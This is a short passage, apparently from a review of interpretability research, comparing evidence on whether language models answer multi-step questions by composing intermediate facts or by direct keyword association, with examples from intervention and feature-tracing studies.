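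Experiments that make the two routes lead to different answers are more informative, but their results vary. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California, the answer followed the two-step route rather than the direct link from Dallas. When Ju and colleagues edited one fact in a chain, the model sometimes still gave the old answer, especially when the first and last entities often occur together. The studies used different models and interventions of different strengths, so their results can't establish which route usually determines the answer.

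In some cases the two accounts do conflict. Lin and colleagues' model trained on shuffled steps did well by adding up signed numbers, but its accuracy fell to chance on problems that required something else. There was no sign that it had another method to use.

Keyword association and compositional inference can also describe different parts of the same computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes the code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. Lindsey and colleagues found that the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards saying "9", as they would in a simple sum. Because the expression continues, the same features also activate others that use the 9 as an intermediate step and multiply it by 3.
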